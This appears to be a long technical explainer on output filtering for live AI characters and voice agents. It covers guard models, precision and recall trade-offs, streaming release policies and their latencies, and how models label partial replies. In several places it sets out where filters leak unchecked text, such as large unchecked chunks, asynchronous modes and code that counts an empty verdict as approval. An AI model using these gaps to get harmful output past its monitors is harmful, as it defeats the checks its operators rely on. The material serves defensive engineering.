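# Real-time output filtering for live AI: how it works and what gets through

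## What does an output filter do in a live AI system?

An output filter checks what a language model generates, before or while it reaches the audience, and can hold back, stop or replace that output. Developers use these filters in chatbots that display their answers as they form, voice assistants, game characters that talk with players, and AI streamers, which are animated characters that perform on live video platforms using words generated by a language model. Often the filter uses a guard model, a separate model that classifies another model's input or output as allowed or not. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), guard models have become a common safety layer because they add a check that does not depend on the generating model behaving well.

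### From a viewer's question to the audience

Suppose a viewer of an AI streamer types into the chat, "I can't sleep before exams, what should I take?", and the character answers aloud to everyone watching. Checks can run at four points in this process.

An input filter can screen a question before it reaches the model. On Twitch, the live streaming platform, a tool called AutoMod screens chat messages with machine learning, and streamers can add their own lists of blocked words. Twitch offers AutoMod to protect people in the chat, but it also acts as an input filter for an AI streamer that takes its prompts from there. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, sent over 107,000 comments to closed test channels and found that AutoMod flagged only 22% of the hateful ones at its strictest setting.

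Even a perfect input filter would miss some harmful responses, because a harmless prompt can lead to one. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) assembled about 29,000 prompt-response pairs, including 160 in which a harmless prompt led to a harmful response. In another 6,091, a harmful prompt led to a harmless response, an exchange that an input filter would have blocked unnecessarily. These counts depend on how the researchers built their dataset, so they don't show how often either case occurs in use, but both clearly do occur.

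The generating model comes next. Its developer has usually trained it to be less likely to produce harmful output, which is called in-model alignment. Whoever runs the character then adds written instructions. Epic Games' *Developing Personas Overview in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* describes how the creator of a talking character in the game Fortnite writes a prompt that sets out who the character is and what it knows, with constraints such as a limit of ten words per reply. Neither training nor instructions can guarantee that a particular sentence will be acceptable, so Li and colleagues treat a moderator on the output as a necessary second guardrail.

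The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it. Most live systems stream the answer, sending it on piece by piece while the model is still producing the rest. An output filter can wait for the complete response (full detection), or it can judge the prefix, the part generated so far, and stop the response midway (partial detection).

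LiveKit's *LLM-Powered Content Filter*, a worked example for developers of voice agents, takes a middle course by checking each reply one sentence at a time. The program collects tokens in a buffer, a store of output that the audience has not yet received, until a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark ends the sentence. It then sends the sentence to a second language model, with instructions to answer only "appropriate" or "inappropriate". An approved sentence goes on to the speech synthesiser. Otherwise the listener hears "Content filtered." and none of the rest of the reply. The code treats any verdict that lacks the word "inappropriate" as approval, so the sentence would also go out if the second model returned an empty or garbled answer.

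That arrangement depends on the system producing text before sound. A cascaded voice system does this because it runs speech recognition, a text model and speech synthesis in sequence. A speech-to-speech model takes in and produces audio directly, with no finished text in between for a filter to check. Fortnite's characters fall between the two designs. According to Epic Games' *LLM Conversations in Unreal Editor for Fortnite*, the language model takes in the player's recorded voice but returns text, which a separate system from ElevenLabs turns into speech, so a filter can still check the text before it is spoken.

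The last check is a person. Neuro-sama, the best-known AI streamer, often appears on screen with its creator, a programmer known as Vedal, who can mute the character by hand. Hu and Freeman (2026), in *Beyond a Conventional Chatbot*, analysed 1,891 comments on a fan channel and found viewers remarking that Vedal sometimes gets too busy managing the character. Manual control also interrupts the show, and it does not scale to a game where thousands of players may each be talking to their own character. In that setting, people check the output afterwards. A player can report what a character said, and Epic receives a text log of the exchange.

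Larger systems have checks at more points than these. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the documentation for its filtering software, also lists checks on the documents the model retrieves, the course of a conversation and the model's use of outside tools. Checks on input and output remain the most common.

### What "live and unscripted" changes

A writer and usually an editor review a scripted character's lines before anyone hears them. Nobody reads a live model's words in advance, and the filter is the only check fast enough to run before they reach the audience. A chat window can at least delete a message after displaying it, but speech can't be taken back. Even deletion can come too late. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* describes a setting that sends tokens to the user immediately while the check runs alongside, and warns that objectionable text may already have arrived by the time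 it fails the check. The useful quantity to measure is exposure, the harmful output that reaches the audience before the filter acts.

The audience is also a source of attacks. Unlike a private chatbot, which talks with one person in each conversation, an AI streamer may have thousands of viewers. Any of them can try a jailbreak, an input designed to make the system produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent, and if one succeeds, everyone else hears the result. Twitch temporarily banned Neuro-sama in early 2023, when the character already drew thousands of concurrent viewers, after remarks that included scepticism about the Holocaust.

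People can also see a lapse after the broadcast, in clips that fans post. The single fan channel from which Hu and Freeman took their comments held 331 videos of clips from January 2023 to April 2025. Fans choose what to clip, and an outrageous sentence is a good candidate, so one lapse may reach more people afterwards than it did live.

### Word lists, classifiers and language models

An output filter can judge text in three ways. The oldest is a word list, which blocks any text that contains a listed word. It is fast and predictable, but it ignores meaning. AutoMod uses machine learning, but the AutoMod audit showed that it relied heavily on slurs and so made similar errors. On two datasets of implicit hate, it caught 6.8% of the hateful messages. When Shukla and colleagues added slurs to hateful messages, AutoMod removed every one. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless messages that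 used sensitive words to teach or encourage.

A small classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It runs quickly and needs little compute. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), its weakness is that it doesn't take the written policy as input. It has to infer the policy from the labelled examples, so adding a rule requires new examples and retraining.

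The third device is a language model that takes instructions along with the text to be judged. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes this approach furthest, applying any written policy a developer supplies and reasoning its way to a verdict that the developer can inspect. The reasoning takes time and computing power, and OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. In sensitive areas such as biology and self-harm, the company internally uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content and a reasoning model to review only that. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some of its launches. A talking character must respond within a fraction of a second and can rarely wait for long reasoning, so live guard models tend to be smaller language models that return a short label.

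Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, is an early open example of that type. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) objected that existing moderation tools, built for posts by people, did not separate the risk in a user's prompt from the risk in an AI system's response. In their example, a user asks an acceptable question about how to buy a tiger in America, and a chatbot gives an unacceptable answer by suggesting stealing one from a zoo. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 13,997 labelled prompts and responses covering six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, drugs, self-harm and criminal planning. The model first writes "safe" or "unsafe", each a single token, and the probability of that token serves as a score.

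Since then, Meta has released three more versions. Other developers have built guards with far more training data, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard (2025), which was trained on 1.19 million examples. They have also built guards that score each token as it streams, guards that accept custom policies, and guards that use the generating model's internal signals, such as *PGuard* (2026).

### Thresholds and the two ways of being wrong

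The filter acts when a guard model's score exceeds a threshold that somebody has set. Any threshold leaves two kinds of error. A miss is harmful output that the filter lets through, and a false alarm is harmless output that it blocks. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that the filter flags. The F1 score combines precision and recall as twice their product divided by their sum.

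Take an invented stream of 10,000 sentences, of which 100 are harmful, and the same guard model at two thresholds.

| Threshold | Flagged | Correctly flagged | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 150 | 80 | 70 | 20 | 53% | 80% | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 70 | 60 | 10 | 40 | 86% | 60% | 0.71 |

The higher threshold has the better F1 score but lets twice as many harmful sentences reach the audience. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, while an operator who fears a ban more than an awkward interruption gives recall more weight.

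The score also depends on how much of the test material is harmful. At the lower threshold, the invented filter misses a fifth of the harmful sentences and blocks 0.7% of the harmless ones, which gives it a score of 0.64. In the dataset of Li and colleagues, about 44% of responses are harmful, and with that mix the same filter would score 0.88 at the same error rates. Harmful sentences are presumably much rarer in an ordinary broadcast than in a test set, so most of a filter's interruptions could be mistakes even if it scores well on a benchmark.

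People also disagree about what counts as harmful. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which an operator can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). In the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the largest version scores 68.9 out of 100 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode on ToxicChat, an English benchmark of user prompts. On another, Aegis, it scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The report's headline average of 90.0 uses whichever mode did better on each benchmark, but someone running a live character has to pick one mode beforehand.

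### Three kinds of unwanted output

The character's reply to the sleepless student can go wrong in several ways. If it recommends a dangerous dose of sleeping pills, that is harmful content, and guard models have categories for it. If it suggests melatonin, most guard models would not flag it, but a platform may not want its characters giving medical advice at all. The character might also malfunction by repeating one sentence over and over or reading its own instructions aloud.

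A brand's or platform's rules can cover much more than ordinary harms. Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026) forbids developers to create characters that are designed to give medical or mental health guidance or that play a romantic partner. These rules concern the design of a character. A filter could enforce them sentence by sentence only if it included them, and most guard models do not. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that guard models typically learn a fixed list of harms. *TRACE* (2026), in a comparison of guard models, lists all four generations of Llama Guard, and Qwen3Guard, as lacking support for custom categories. Inan and colleagues had presented Llama Guard as adaptable because a user can write different categories into its prompt, so the disagreement is partly over what counts as support.

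Models that accept a custom policy apply it unreliably. Zhang and colleagues gave models conversations together with policies of about twenty rules each and asked which rules each conversation had broken. The best model, GPT-5.5, identified exactly the right set in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent of one another. This fell to 35.3% when exceptions and conditions linked the rules, and to 12.9% when the policies were written in invented concepts. A live filter has an easier task, since it only needs to detect whether any rule has been broken, but it has much less time than a large general model takes to apply a long policy.

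Neither Llama Guard nor Qwen3Guard includes malfunction in its harm categories, and it is hard to say how much of it a filter should catch. Jessa Lingel, who studied Neuro-sama's audience, says in Annenberg School for Communication's *What Makes an AI Livestreamer Seem Real?* that the character's glitches are a key part of its appeal. On a customer service line, glitches would be unwelcome. Filters can also cause malfunctions. LiveKit's example filter releases text only when a sentence ends in punctuation, so if the model omits the final full stop, the filter drops the last words of the reply without notifying the listener.

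## How long can a filter hold the output back, and what can it do when it objects?

A guard model only returns a verdict. The program around it controls when each piece of text goes out and what happens after a flag. LiveKit, for example, checks text sentence by sentence and responds to a flag with a fixed phrase. Other developers choose differently, depending on how much delay and exposure they can accept.

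### Four release policies

Full detection is the most cautious policy. Nothing the guard model flags reaches the audience, but the audience waits for the whole reply before receiving any of it.

At the other extreme, the program releases each token as soon as the model writes it, checks the text in the background, and retracts it if the check flags it. This adds no delay, but harmful text can get out before a flag stops the stream.

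Two intermediate policies hold the reply back in chunks, often one sentence long. In the simpler one, the model stops after each chunk, waits for the guard model's verdict, and resumes once the program has released the chunk. In the other, the model writes the next chunk while the guard model checks the previous one. Both policies check every chunk before it goes out, so the exposure is the same and only the delay differs.

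The user can hear part of a harmful answer before the filter objects, because the program can't recall a chunk it has already approved. Suppose the character tells the sleepless student, "Start with one tablet. If you're still awake in ten minutes, take two more, and keep going." A filter that works sentence by sentence would probably release the first sentence and flag the second, by which time the student would have heard half of the advice. The first half does little damage by itself here, but a guard model that needs three or four sentences to recognise a harmful answer will have let most of a short one through.

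### What the waiting costs

In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated the delay under three of these policies, leaving out release at once. They trained SentGuard, a guard model, to judge unfinished replies at the end of each sentence. They measured the delay on simulated streams, replayed from responses in their test data, rather than on a live service. The average response had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and one check took 36 milliseconds (ms) on average. They varied the speed of the generating model from 20 to 320 tokens per second and calculated how much the filter delayed the end of the reply.

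Full detection needs one check at the end, so the reply finishes 36 ms late. Pausing after each chunk needs 16 checks, and the model is idle during each one, so the reply finishes 16 × 36 = 576 ms late, whatever the model's speed.

Overlapping the checks with generation hides nearly all of that delay. At 20 tokens per second, the model takes 500 ms to write a ten-token chunk, and the check on the previous chunk finishes well within that time. Only the last chunk's check has no generation to overlap with, so the reply finishes 36 ms late. The same holds up to 160 tokens per second, where a chunk takes 62.5 ms.

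At 320 tokens per second, a chunk takes 31.25 ms to write and 36 ms to check, so the checks fall another 4.75 ms behind with each chunk. Fifteen of the 16 checks overlap with a following chunk, so the added delay is 15 × 4.75 + 36 = 107.25 ms. Yu and colleagues report 102.5 ms, which comes from counting 14 of these 4.75 ms lags instead of 15, but the difference is too small to matter. In general, if n chunks each take c to write and g to check, the added delay is g when c ≥ g and ng − (n − 1)c when c < g.

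All these figures measure when the reply ends, but an audience mostly notices when it begins. At 20 tokens per second, an unfiltered reply could start to appear after 50 ms. With either chunk policy, the first chunk has to fill (500 ms) and pass its check (36 ms) before the audience receives anything, so the 36 ms figure leaves out about half a second of silence. The table applies the same timings to all four policies at 20 tokens per second, counting from when the model starts to write.

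| Release policy | First words go out after | Reply finishes late by | What can reach the audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything first | 8,036 ms | 36 ms | Nothing that the guard flags |
| Release at once, retract later | 50 ms | 0 ms | Everything written before the flag |
| Pause after each chunk | 536 ms | 576 ms | Chunks approved before the flag |
| Check one chunk while generating the next | 536 ms | 36 ms | Chunks approved before the flag |

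A faster model shortens the wait more than a faster guard does. At 160 tokens per second, the first chunk goes out after about 99 ms, and even full detection takes about a second. Longer sentences lengthen the wait. Ten tokens is seven or eight words, and a sentence of 25 tokens would take 1.25 seconds to write at the slowest speed, 20 tokens per second. The choice of policy hardly matters for very short replies. Epic gives the example of a Fortnite character limited to ten words per reply, which is about 13 tokens and takes 0.65 seconds to write at the slowest speed. The whole reply is then a single chunk, so there is little reason to release any of it early.

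For a talking character, the gap between 576 ms and 36 ms may not matter either. At 150 words a minute, a speech synthesiser takes about three seconds to say ten tokens. A model that pauses for every check still delivers a new chunk every 536 ms, so the synthesiser always has words waiting. The listener would notice the delay before the first chunk but probably not the later ones. Overlapping matters more in a chat window, where text can appear as fast as the model writes it.

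Individual checks can also cause delays that the averages don't show. A three-word sentence at 160 tokens per second takes roughly 25 ms to write, which is less time than it takes to check. A guard model that is usually fast may sometimes be slow, and a single 600 ms check would stall an overlapped stream even at 20 tokens per second. Calling a guard model over the internet also adds a network round trip to every check.

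### What commercial filters do by default

The filters from OpenAI, Amazon Bedrock (Amazon's service for running language models), Azure OpenAI (Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models) and NVIDIA can all check streamed text before releasing it, and all can also release it unchecked. They differ in which they do by default. The companies describe how their filters handle streaming in *Streaming vs Blocking* (OpenAI), *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (Amazon), *Content streaming* (Microsoft) and *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* (NVIDIA).

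| Product | Default | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Guardrails | Checks the complete reply, then releases it | Releases text at once and checks in parallel |
| Amazon Bedrock | Checks one or more chunks, then releases them | Releases chunks at once and checks in the background |
| Azure OpenAI | Checks each chunk, then releases it | Releases tokens at once and checks in the background |
| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails, with streaming on | Releases each chunk, then checks it | Checks each chunk, then releases it |

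NeMo Guardrails differs from the others when streaming is on. By default, it sends each chunk of 200 tokens to the user before checking it, and if the check fails, it ends the stream with an error message. The average response in the SentGuard simulation is shorter than 200 tokens, so an entire harmful answer could go out before the first check. With streaming off, NeMo Guardrails waits for the complete response, as OpenAI's library does.

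It is less clear how much time sending text before checking it saves. NVIDIA's current documentation describes the buffer as filling to 200 tokens before the program sends anything, even in this mode. If so, a user whose model generates 20 tokens per second waits ten seconds for the first words in either mode, and sending first saves only the time the check takes. NVIDIA's earlier article described sending text immediately, which would remove the ten-second wait but leave users just as exposed to unchecked text.

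In any of these products, chunk size is a compromise between delay and accuracy. NVIDIA recommends chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, such as detecting invented facts. It warns that 128-token chunks reduce the delay but can cause the filter to miss a violation that spans two chunks. To reduce that risk, the program rechecks the last 50 tokens of each chunk with the next one, so with 200-token chunks the second check covers tokens 151 to 400. NVIDIA also gives a "safety-first" example that holds back 300 tokens at a time. A model writing 20 tokens per second takes 15 seconds to fill that buffer. Most spoken replies would end sooner, so in a live conversation this setting amounts to full detection, in which the filter checks the whole reply before releasing any of it.

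Microsoft guarantees that Azure's asynchronous filter, its faster mode, will send a signal within about 1,000 characters of the text that broke the policy. In English that is roughly 170 words, or more than a minute of speech. In Microsoft's sample, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", the model starts to write them, and the filter's copyright flag covers characters 65 to 1,056. The company recommends the default mode for any application that can't remove content after displaying it, which would include anything that speaks. The filter reports how far it has fully checked the text, so a developer could hold the output back until that position catches up, but that would bring back the delay that the asynchronous mode was supposed to remove.

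When Microsoft (2023) announced that mode, only trusted customers who applied and were approved could use it. Customers can now turn it on themselves if they have permission to edit their organisation's filter settings.

On Bedrock, the asynchronous mode blocks only the chunks that come after the filter has found a problem. It also can't mask sensitive information, presumably because masking has to happen before the text goes out. For Bedrock's agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default of 50 characters between checks, about eight words. A longer interval means fewer checks and larger chunks.

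Voice products can use the time it takes to speak a reply to check it. OpenAI's *음성 에이전트 구축*, the Korean edition of a guide to building voice agents, describes checks that run every 100 characters of the reply's text, or when the text is complete. Speaking the words usually takes longer than generating them, so OpenAI expects the check to find most violations before the user hears them. This gives less assurance than holding the audio back until the check has finished, because the user could still hear a violation if the check is slow or the violation comes early in the reply.

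### Cutting off and stock lines

The simplest response to a flag is to stop. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes a classifier that ends the stream mid-reply with the stop reason "refusal". The developer must then supply whatever the user sees or hears next. To keep later requests from being refused too, the developer must also remove or rephrase the turn that caused the flag, or clear the conversation. Removing the single turn is better for a show, because an AI streamer that clears its history loses everything it has said and heard that evening.

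The refusal arrives as a successful response, not an error, so a program that checks only for errors could leave its character silent mid-sentence without alerting anyone.

Stopping early also saves computing power. Across five benchmarks, Yu and colleagues found that SentGuard first flagged unsafe responses after 5% to 27% of the text, depending on the benchmark, and saved between 64 and 451 tokens on average. These averages imply that the first flag came very roughly 20 tokens, or about 15 words, into the response on every benchmark. If the system released text immediately, users would typically see that much of a response the guard catches, which is a tenth of what NeMo Guardrails sends out in one default chunk.

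Most programs fill the gap after a cut with a stock line, which can go out immediately because it needs no generation or checking. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, combined a stock line with retraction. Fortune (2025) reported that its R1 model, in the company's app, would begin to type out an account of the Tiananmen massacre, then delete it and display "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." That filter enforced state censorship, but a filter for any other policy could work the same way.

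Many users posted about the deletions on social media, which drew attention to what had been removed. The deletions also removed harmless text. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test in which the chatbot had already named several scientists in a list of Chinese Nobel laureates. When it reached "Liu", the start of the dissident Liu Xiaobo's name, the whole answer vanished.

A stock line has the same weakness on a stage, because it tells the audience that the filter has acted, even when the filter was wrong. At the lower threshold in the invented stream of 10,000 sentences, an audience would hear the line 150 times, nearly half of them by mistake. Writers can prepare several deflections in the character's voice, which would make the interruptions less obvious but wouldn't reduce their number.

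Developers can find out how often this would happen before they go live. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a detect mode in which the filter evaluates text but takes no action. Running a character in this mode during rehearsal would let the operator count the flags and see which were mistakes.

### Writing the passage again

Regeneration is meant to keep the conversation going. *CARE* (2025) describes a method that uses a buffer of a fixed number of tokens, b. The guard model checks the user's question together with the text the audience has received and the text in the buffer. If it judges the text unsafe, the program deletes the b tokens in the buffer and returns the generating model's internal state to the point just before it wrote them. The program then steers the model towards a safer continuation and generates b new tokens.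 In the "introspection" version, the model assesses what went wrong before it continues.

Each rollback makes the audience wait while the model rewrites the buffer. With an illustrative buffer of 40 tokens, the wait is two seconds at 20 tokens per second and a quarter of a second at 160. The method measures this delay in "wait tokens", the average number of extra tokens a user must wait for because of rollbacks. A larger buffer lets the program go back further but makes every rollback slower. Text that has left the buffer can't be withdrawn, so the new passage has to follow on from what the character has already said.

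The Qwen team used the method to demonstrate the streaming version of its guard model. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, a guard that scores each token as it arrives doesn't have to rerun a full generative model for every check, so frequent checks take much less computation. The rewriting still takes just as long.

A rewrite can fail its check too. If each attempt had an independent one-in-five chance of failing, three in a row would fail once in 125 times. But the attempts are not independent, because they all follow the same question and opening words, so repeated failures are likely to be more common than that. *CARE* limits the number of tokens that the program may rewrite. A live character needs such a limit, and a stock line to say when it reaches the limit.

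### Switching to another model

A program can also have a different model write the reply. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes how developers can have a second Claude model answer when a safety classifier stops the first. These classifiers mainly cover areas such as cyberattacks and biology, so they would not enforce the rules of a game or a show, but the same procedure would work with a filter that did.

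If the classifier declines a request before any output, the user waits through the failed attempt before seeing the first words. If it intervenes midway through a streamed reply, a second model continues from the text already written. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, stress that the program discards nothing it has already streamed. Switching models therefore does not reduce the user's exposure to that text, and the second model has to bring a sentence the first one started to a sensible end. If the developer has not requested streaming, the program drops the partial reply and the second model starts from the beginning.

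The replacement model may also answer later turns. For about an hour after a switch, Anthropic's system sends the conversation directly to the second model to avoid paying for attempts that would probably fail again. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that users of Anthropic's own apps see a notice and a label naming the model that answered, and that the conversation stays on the less capable model unless the user changes it back.

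If a second model answers when the first refuses, an assistant may lose only a little quality. A performing character might become duller or start to talk differently, because its manner comes partly from the model and not just from its instructions. The second model also needs checks at least as good as the first's. The AI-generated sitcom *Nothing, Forever* got into trouble after a switch of model. If the second model is overloaded, Anthropic's system returns the original refusal, so the developer still needs something for the character to say.

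### Broadcast delay and a person at the controls

Radio and television stations have long sent live programmes out several seconds late, so that a producer who hears something unacceptable can cut it before it reaches the transmitter. An AI streamer can do the same by delaying its video.

The delay has to be long enough for a person to act. At 150 words a minute, a ten-word sentence takes four seconds to say. An operator who judges by ear needs another second or two to react, so removing the whole sentence requires a delay of about six seconds. In a cascaded voice system, an operator who reads the text on a screen can start sooner.

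A delay also helps the automatic filter. With a ten-second delay, the program could complete and check the whole 160-token reply from the SentGuard example before the audience heard its first word. That takes 8.04 seconds at 20 tokens per second, and the character would not have to pause in the studio. Full detection therefore becomes possible in a broadcast, even though it looks far too slow for a conversation.

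A ten-second delay makes it harder for the character to talk with its audience. Viewers hear each remark ten seconds late, on top of the ordinary lag of an internet stream. Even if a viewer replies at once, the character has said at least 25 more words before receiving the reply. Jokes from the chat arrive after the subject has changed, and viewers wait ten seconds longer for answers to their questions. People who only watch lose nothing, but a show built on talking to its audience feels less live. In a game or on a telephone line, where one person talks directly with the character, the same delay would fall between every question and answer, and few people would put up with that.

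Besides cutting the sound, an operator can hand the conversation to a person. On a stream with a human host, the host can talk while the character is silent, and a customer service line can transfer the caller to a member of staff. Someone has to be available to take over, and the number of people needed depends on the number of flags. If the invented stream of 10,000 sentences represented an hour's output across a service, its 150 flags would require a decision every 24 seconds on average, and nearly half of those decisions would be about harmless sentences. One person might keep up for a while if the filter had already stopped the output and they only had to decide what to do next. Nobody could do that while also checking the other 9,850 sentences for anything the filter missed.

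## How does a guard model judge a sentence that is not finished?

Any filter that releases part of a reply early needs a guard model that can judge unfinished text. Most guards are trained only on complete responses, so they work poorly when a developer gives them the reply so far at each check and treats it as complete.

Li and colleagues trained four classifiers on complete responses, then tested each on whole responses and on prefixes that grew one token at a time. The largest, with seven billion parameters, scored 92.75 on whole responses and 78.60 on prefixes in macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses. The score fell because the classifier raised more false alarms. On prefixes, it stopped 37% of harmless responses, up from 7% on whole responses, though it also caught 98% of harmful ones, up from 92%. These prefix results came from the most lenient setting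 tested, which stopped a response only after ten prefixes had scored at least 0.9. The three smaller classifiers lost between 3 and 10 points of macro F1.

Checking a reply after every token gives a guard model many chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose the guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless prefixes, and its errors are independent. Over a reply of 160 tokens, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁶⁰, or about 80%. With 16 checks instead of 160, it is about 15%. The true figures would be lower, because neighbouring prefixes are nearly identical and real errors cluster. A guard trained only on finished text may also treat a prefix as the whole message, such as "The easiest way to break into a house" in a reply about home security.

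Guards built for streaming also learn from prefixes, and they differ mainly in how their developers decide to label each prefix. For example, a viewer asks an AI streamer how to get home when the bus is full, and the character answers, "Let the crowd board first, slip in by the back door, and ride home without paying." The advice becomes plainly bad only at the last word. The stopping points below are based on each guard's rules and invented scores, not on runs of the models.

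### Counting harmful words

Li and colleagues' own guard, the Streaming Content Monitor, scores every token as the generating model writes it. To train it, they needed a harmful or harmless label for every token in thousands of responses, which would take far too long to produce by hand.

The researchers made the labels in stages. A language model split each response into sentences and marked each one as harmful or harmless. The researchers dropped any response whose sentence labels contradicted the label for the whole response. Software that identifies parts of speech then picked out the content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, in the harmful sentences. Those words received the label "harmful", and all others "harmless". In the bus reply, "crowd" would count as harmful along with "slip" and "paying", although crowds have nothing to do with fare dodging.

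The researchers also tried two subtler methods. One marked tokens whose probabilities differed greatly between an uncensored model and a safety-trained model. The other had GPT-4o-mini delete words until a response became harmless, and marked the deleted words. The crude labels worked best. A monitor with 1.5 billion parameters scored 97.9 in macro F1 when trained on them, compared with 92.8 for the deletion labels and 89.9 for the probability labels. But these scores measure how well the monitor sorts whole responses, so they don't show that it picks out the right words. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) argues that there may be no right words to pick out, because harm often lies in how words combine and a single token has no stable label.

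During training, the monitor minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are:

L = α·L_tok + (1 − α)·L_hol + β·L_logic

L_tok penalises wrong scores for individual tokens. L_hol penalises a wrong verdict on the whole response. A second output layer gives this verdict after the last token. The layer is meant to make the monitor's internal representation of early tokens carry some information about how such responses tend to end, and the researchers remove it after training. The constants α and β set the weight of each loss.

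L_logic enforces a simple rule: if a response is harmful, at least one of its tokens must be harmful too. Let h be the predicted probability that the whole response is harmful, and t the highest score of any token. Then

L_logic = −log(1 − h + h·t)

If h is 0.9 and the highest token score, t, is 0.1, the penalty is 1.66. If t rises to 0.9, the penalty drops to 0.09. The rule works in only one direction. If h is 0.1 and t is 0.9, the penalty is just 0.01, so this logic term does almost nothing to discourage harmful token scores in a harmless response, and training has to rely on the token labels for that. An experiment without the term fits this reading. The seven-billion-parameter monitor caught 92.4% of harmful responses instead of 97.2%, but it let through 99.3% of harmless ones instead of 97.7%.

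A single high score need not stop the reply. The program counts the tokens that score at least θ and stops at token i once the count reaches k:

stop if (number of tokens j ≤ i with c_j ≥ θ) ≥ k

Here c_j is the score of token j. As k rises from 1 to 10, precision increases from about 0.84 to 0.98, while recall falls from about 0.99 to 0.91. Roughly one stop in six is a mistake at k = 1, while about one harmful response in eleven gets through at k = 10. Li and colleagues suggest a low k for children's content and a higher one for customer service, where needless interruptions are damaging. For their largest monitor they chose k = 4 and θ = 0.7, which brought its macro F1 on prefixes to 97.45.

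The choice of k also affects how much harmful text the user sees. In the dataset's harmful responses, 46% of sentences and 33% of words are labeled harmful, so about seven in ten words in a harmful sentence carry the label. A monitor that reproduced those labels would need about six words of a harmful sentence to collect four flags, and about fourteen to collect ten. Because flags never expire, a character telling a long, harmless story has more chances to collect four stray flags than one giving a short answer. An operator whose character talks at length might do better to count flags over only the last few sentences.

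Suppose the monitor starts flagging content words in the bus reply at "slip". With k = 4, it stops after counting "slip", "back", "door" and "ride", while with k = 1 it would stop at "slip".

### Finding the word where harm begins

Qwen3Guard-Stream is trained to recognise the point at which a reply becomes unsafe. It is a Qwen3 language model with two classification heads, which are small output layers that turn the model's internal state into probabilities. One head classifies the user's question once, when it is complete, while the other classifies the reply at every token. Both give a severity (safe, controversial or unsafe) and a category of harm.

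The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* explains how the team turned labels for whole responses into labels for tokens. They cut each unsafe response after every token in turn and had several language models continue it. The full-response version of Qwen3Guard then classified each completed response. This test flagged a token if at least 85% of the responses continued from that point were unsafe or controversial, a threshold that agreed well with human labels in a pilot.

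By itself, that test would put the boundary too early, because language models can drift into harmful text even from a harmless prefix. The team therefore had a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, judge each suspect prefix as it stood, without guessing what came next. The boundary is the first token i for which

(share of unsafe continuations after token i) ≥ 0.85, and the judge finds the prefix up to i unsafe

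Every token before the boundary counts as safe. The boundary token and every token after it take the label of the whole response. The training loss for a response is the average over all its tokens, and mistakes about the category of harm count only where the true label is unsafe or controversial.

The table applies both tests to the bus reply, with 16 invented continuations at each point.

| Reply so far | Harmful continuations | Does the prefix already break a rule? | Label |
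|---|---|---|---|
| Let the crowd board first, | 2 of 16 (13%) | No | Safe |
| … slip | 9 of 16 (56%) | No | Safe |
| … in by the back door, | 11 of 16 (69%) | No | Safe |
| … and ride home without | 15 of 16 (94%) | No | Safe |
| … paying | 16 of 16 (100%) | Yes | Unsafe |

At "without", nearly every continuation ends badly, but the judge finds nothing wrong yet, since the sentence could still end "without standing".

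In the team's tests, a reply counted as unsafe only when the guard flagged two tokens in a row. This prevents one stray score from cutting off a harmless reply, but it delays the cut by one token. In the example, the guard flags "paying" and then the full stop, so the cut comes after the character has given all of the advice. If the program sends out each token as soon as the guard scores it, the audience hears the whole sentence, and the cut only prevents the next one.

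### Forecasting the rest of the reply

*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) presents StreamGuard, a guard that estimates how harmful the finished reply is likely to be instead of looking for a boundary. One example in the paper is "To build a bomb, first you must", which contains no instructions yet but will probably continue into some. A guard that looks for a boundary might still classify it as safe, while StreamGuard should already predict a high level of harm.

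They define the value of a prefix as the expected harm of its likely continuations:

V(x, y≤t) = E[O(x, y≤t + continuation)]

Here x is the user's question, y≤t is the reply up to token t, and O is a judge's score for the completed reply, from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). E means the average over all likely continuations. Nobody can compute that average exactly, so the researchers sampled M continuations and averaged their scores:

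v_t = (1/M) × (sum of the M scores)

StreamGuard's training target for each prefix is an average over 16 continuations, four from each of four models in the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. For the last token of a response, the target is the known label instead. StreamGuard learns to predict these targets from the prefix alone, so it doesn't have to generate any continuations while the character is talking.

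The percentages in the bus table are therefore StreamGuard's training targets. With a threshold of 0.5 and the same two-in-a-row rule, StreamGuard flags "slip" and "in" and stops the reply there, nine words before "paying".

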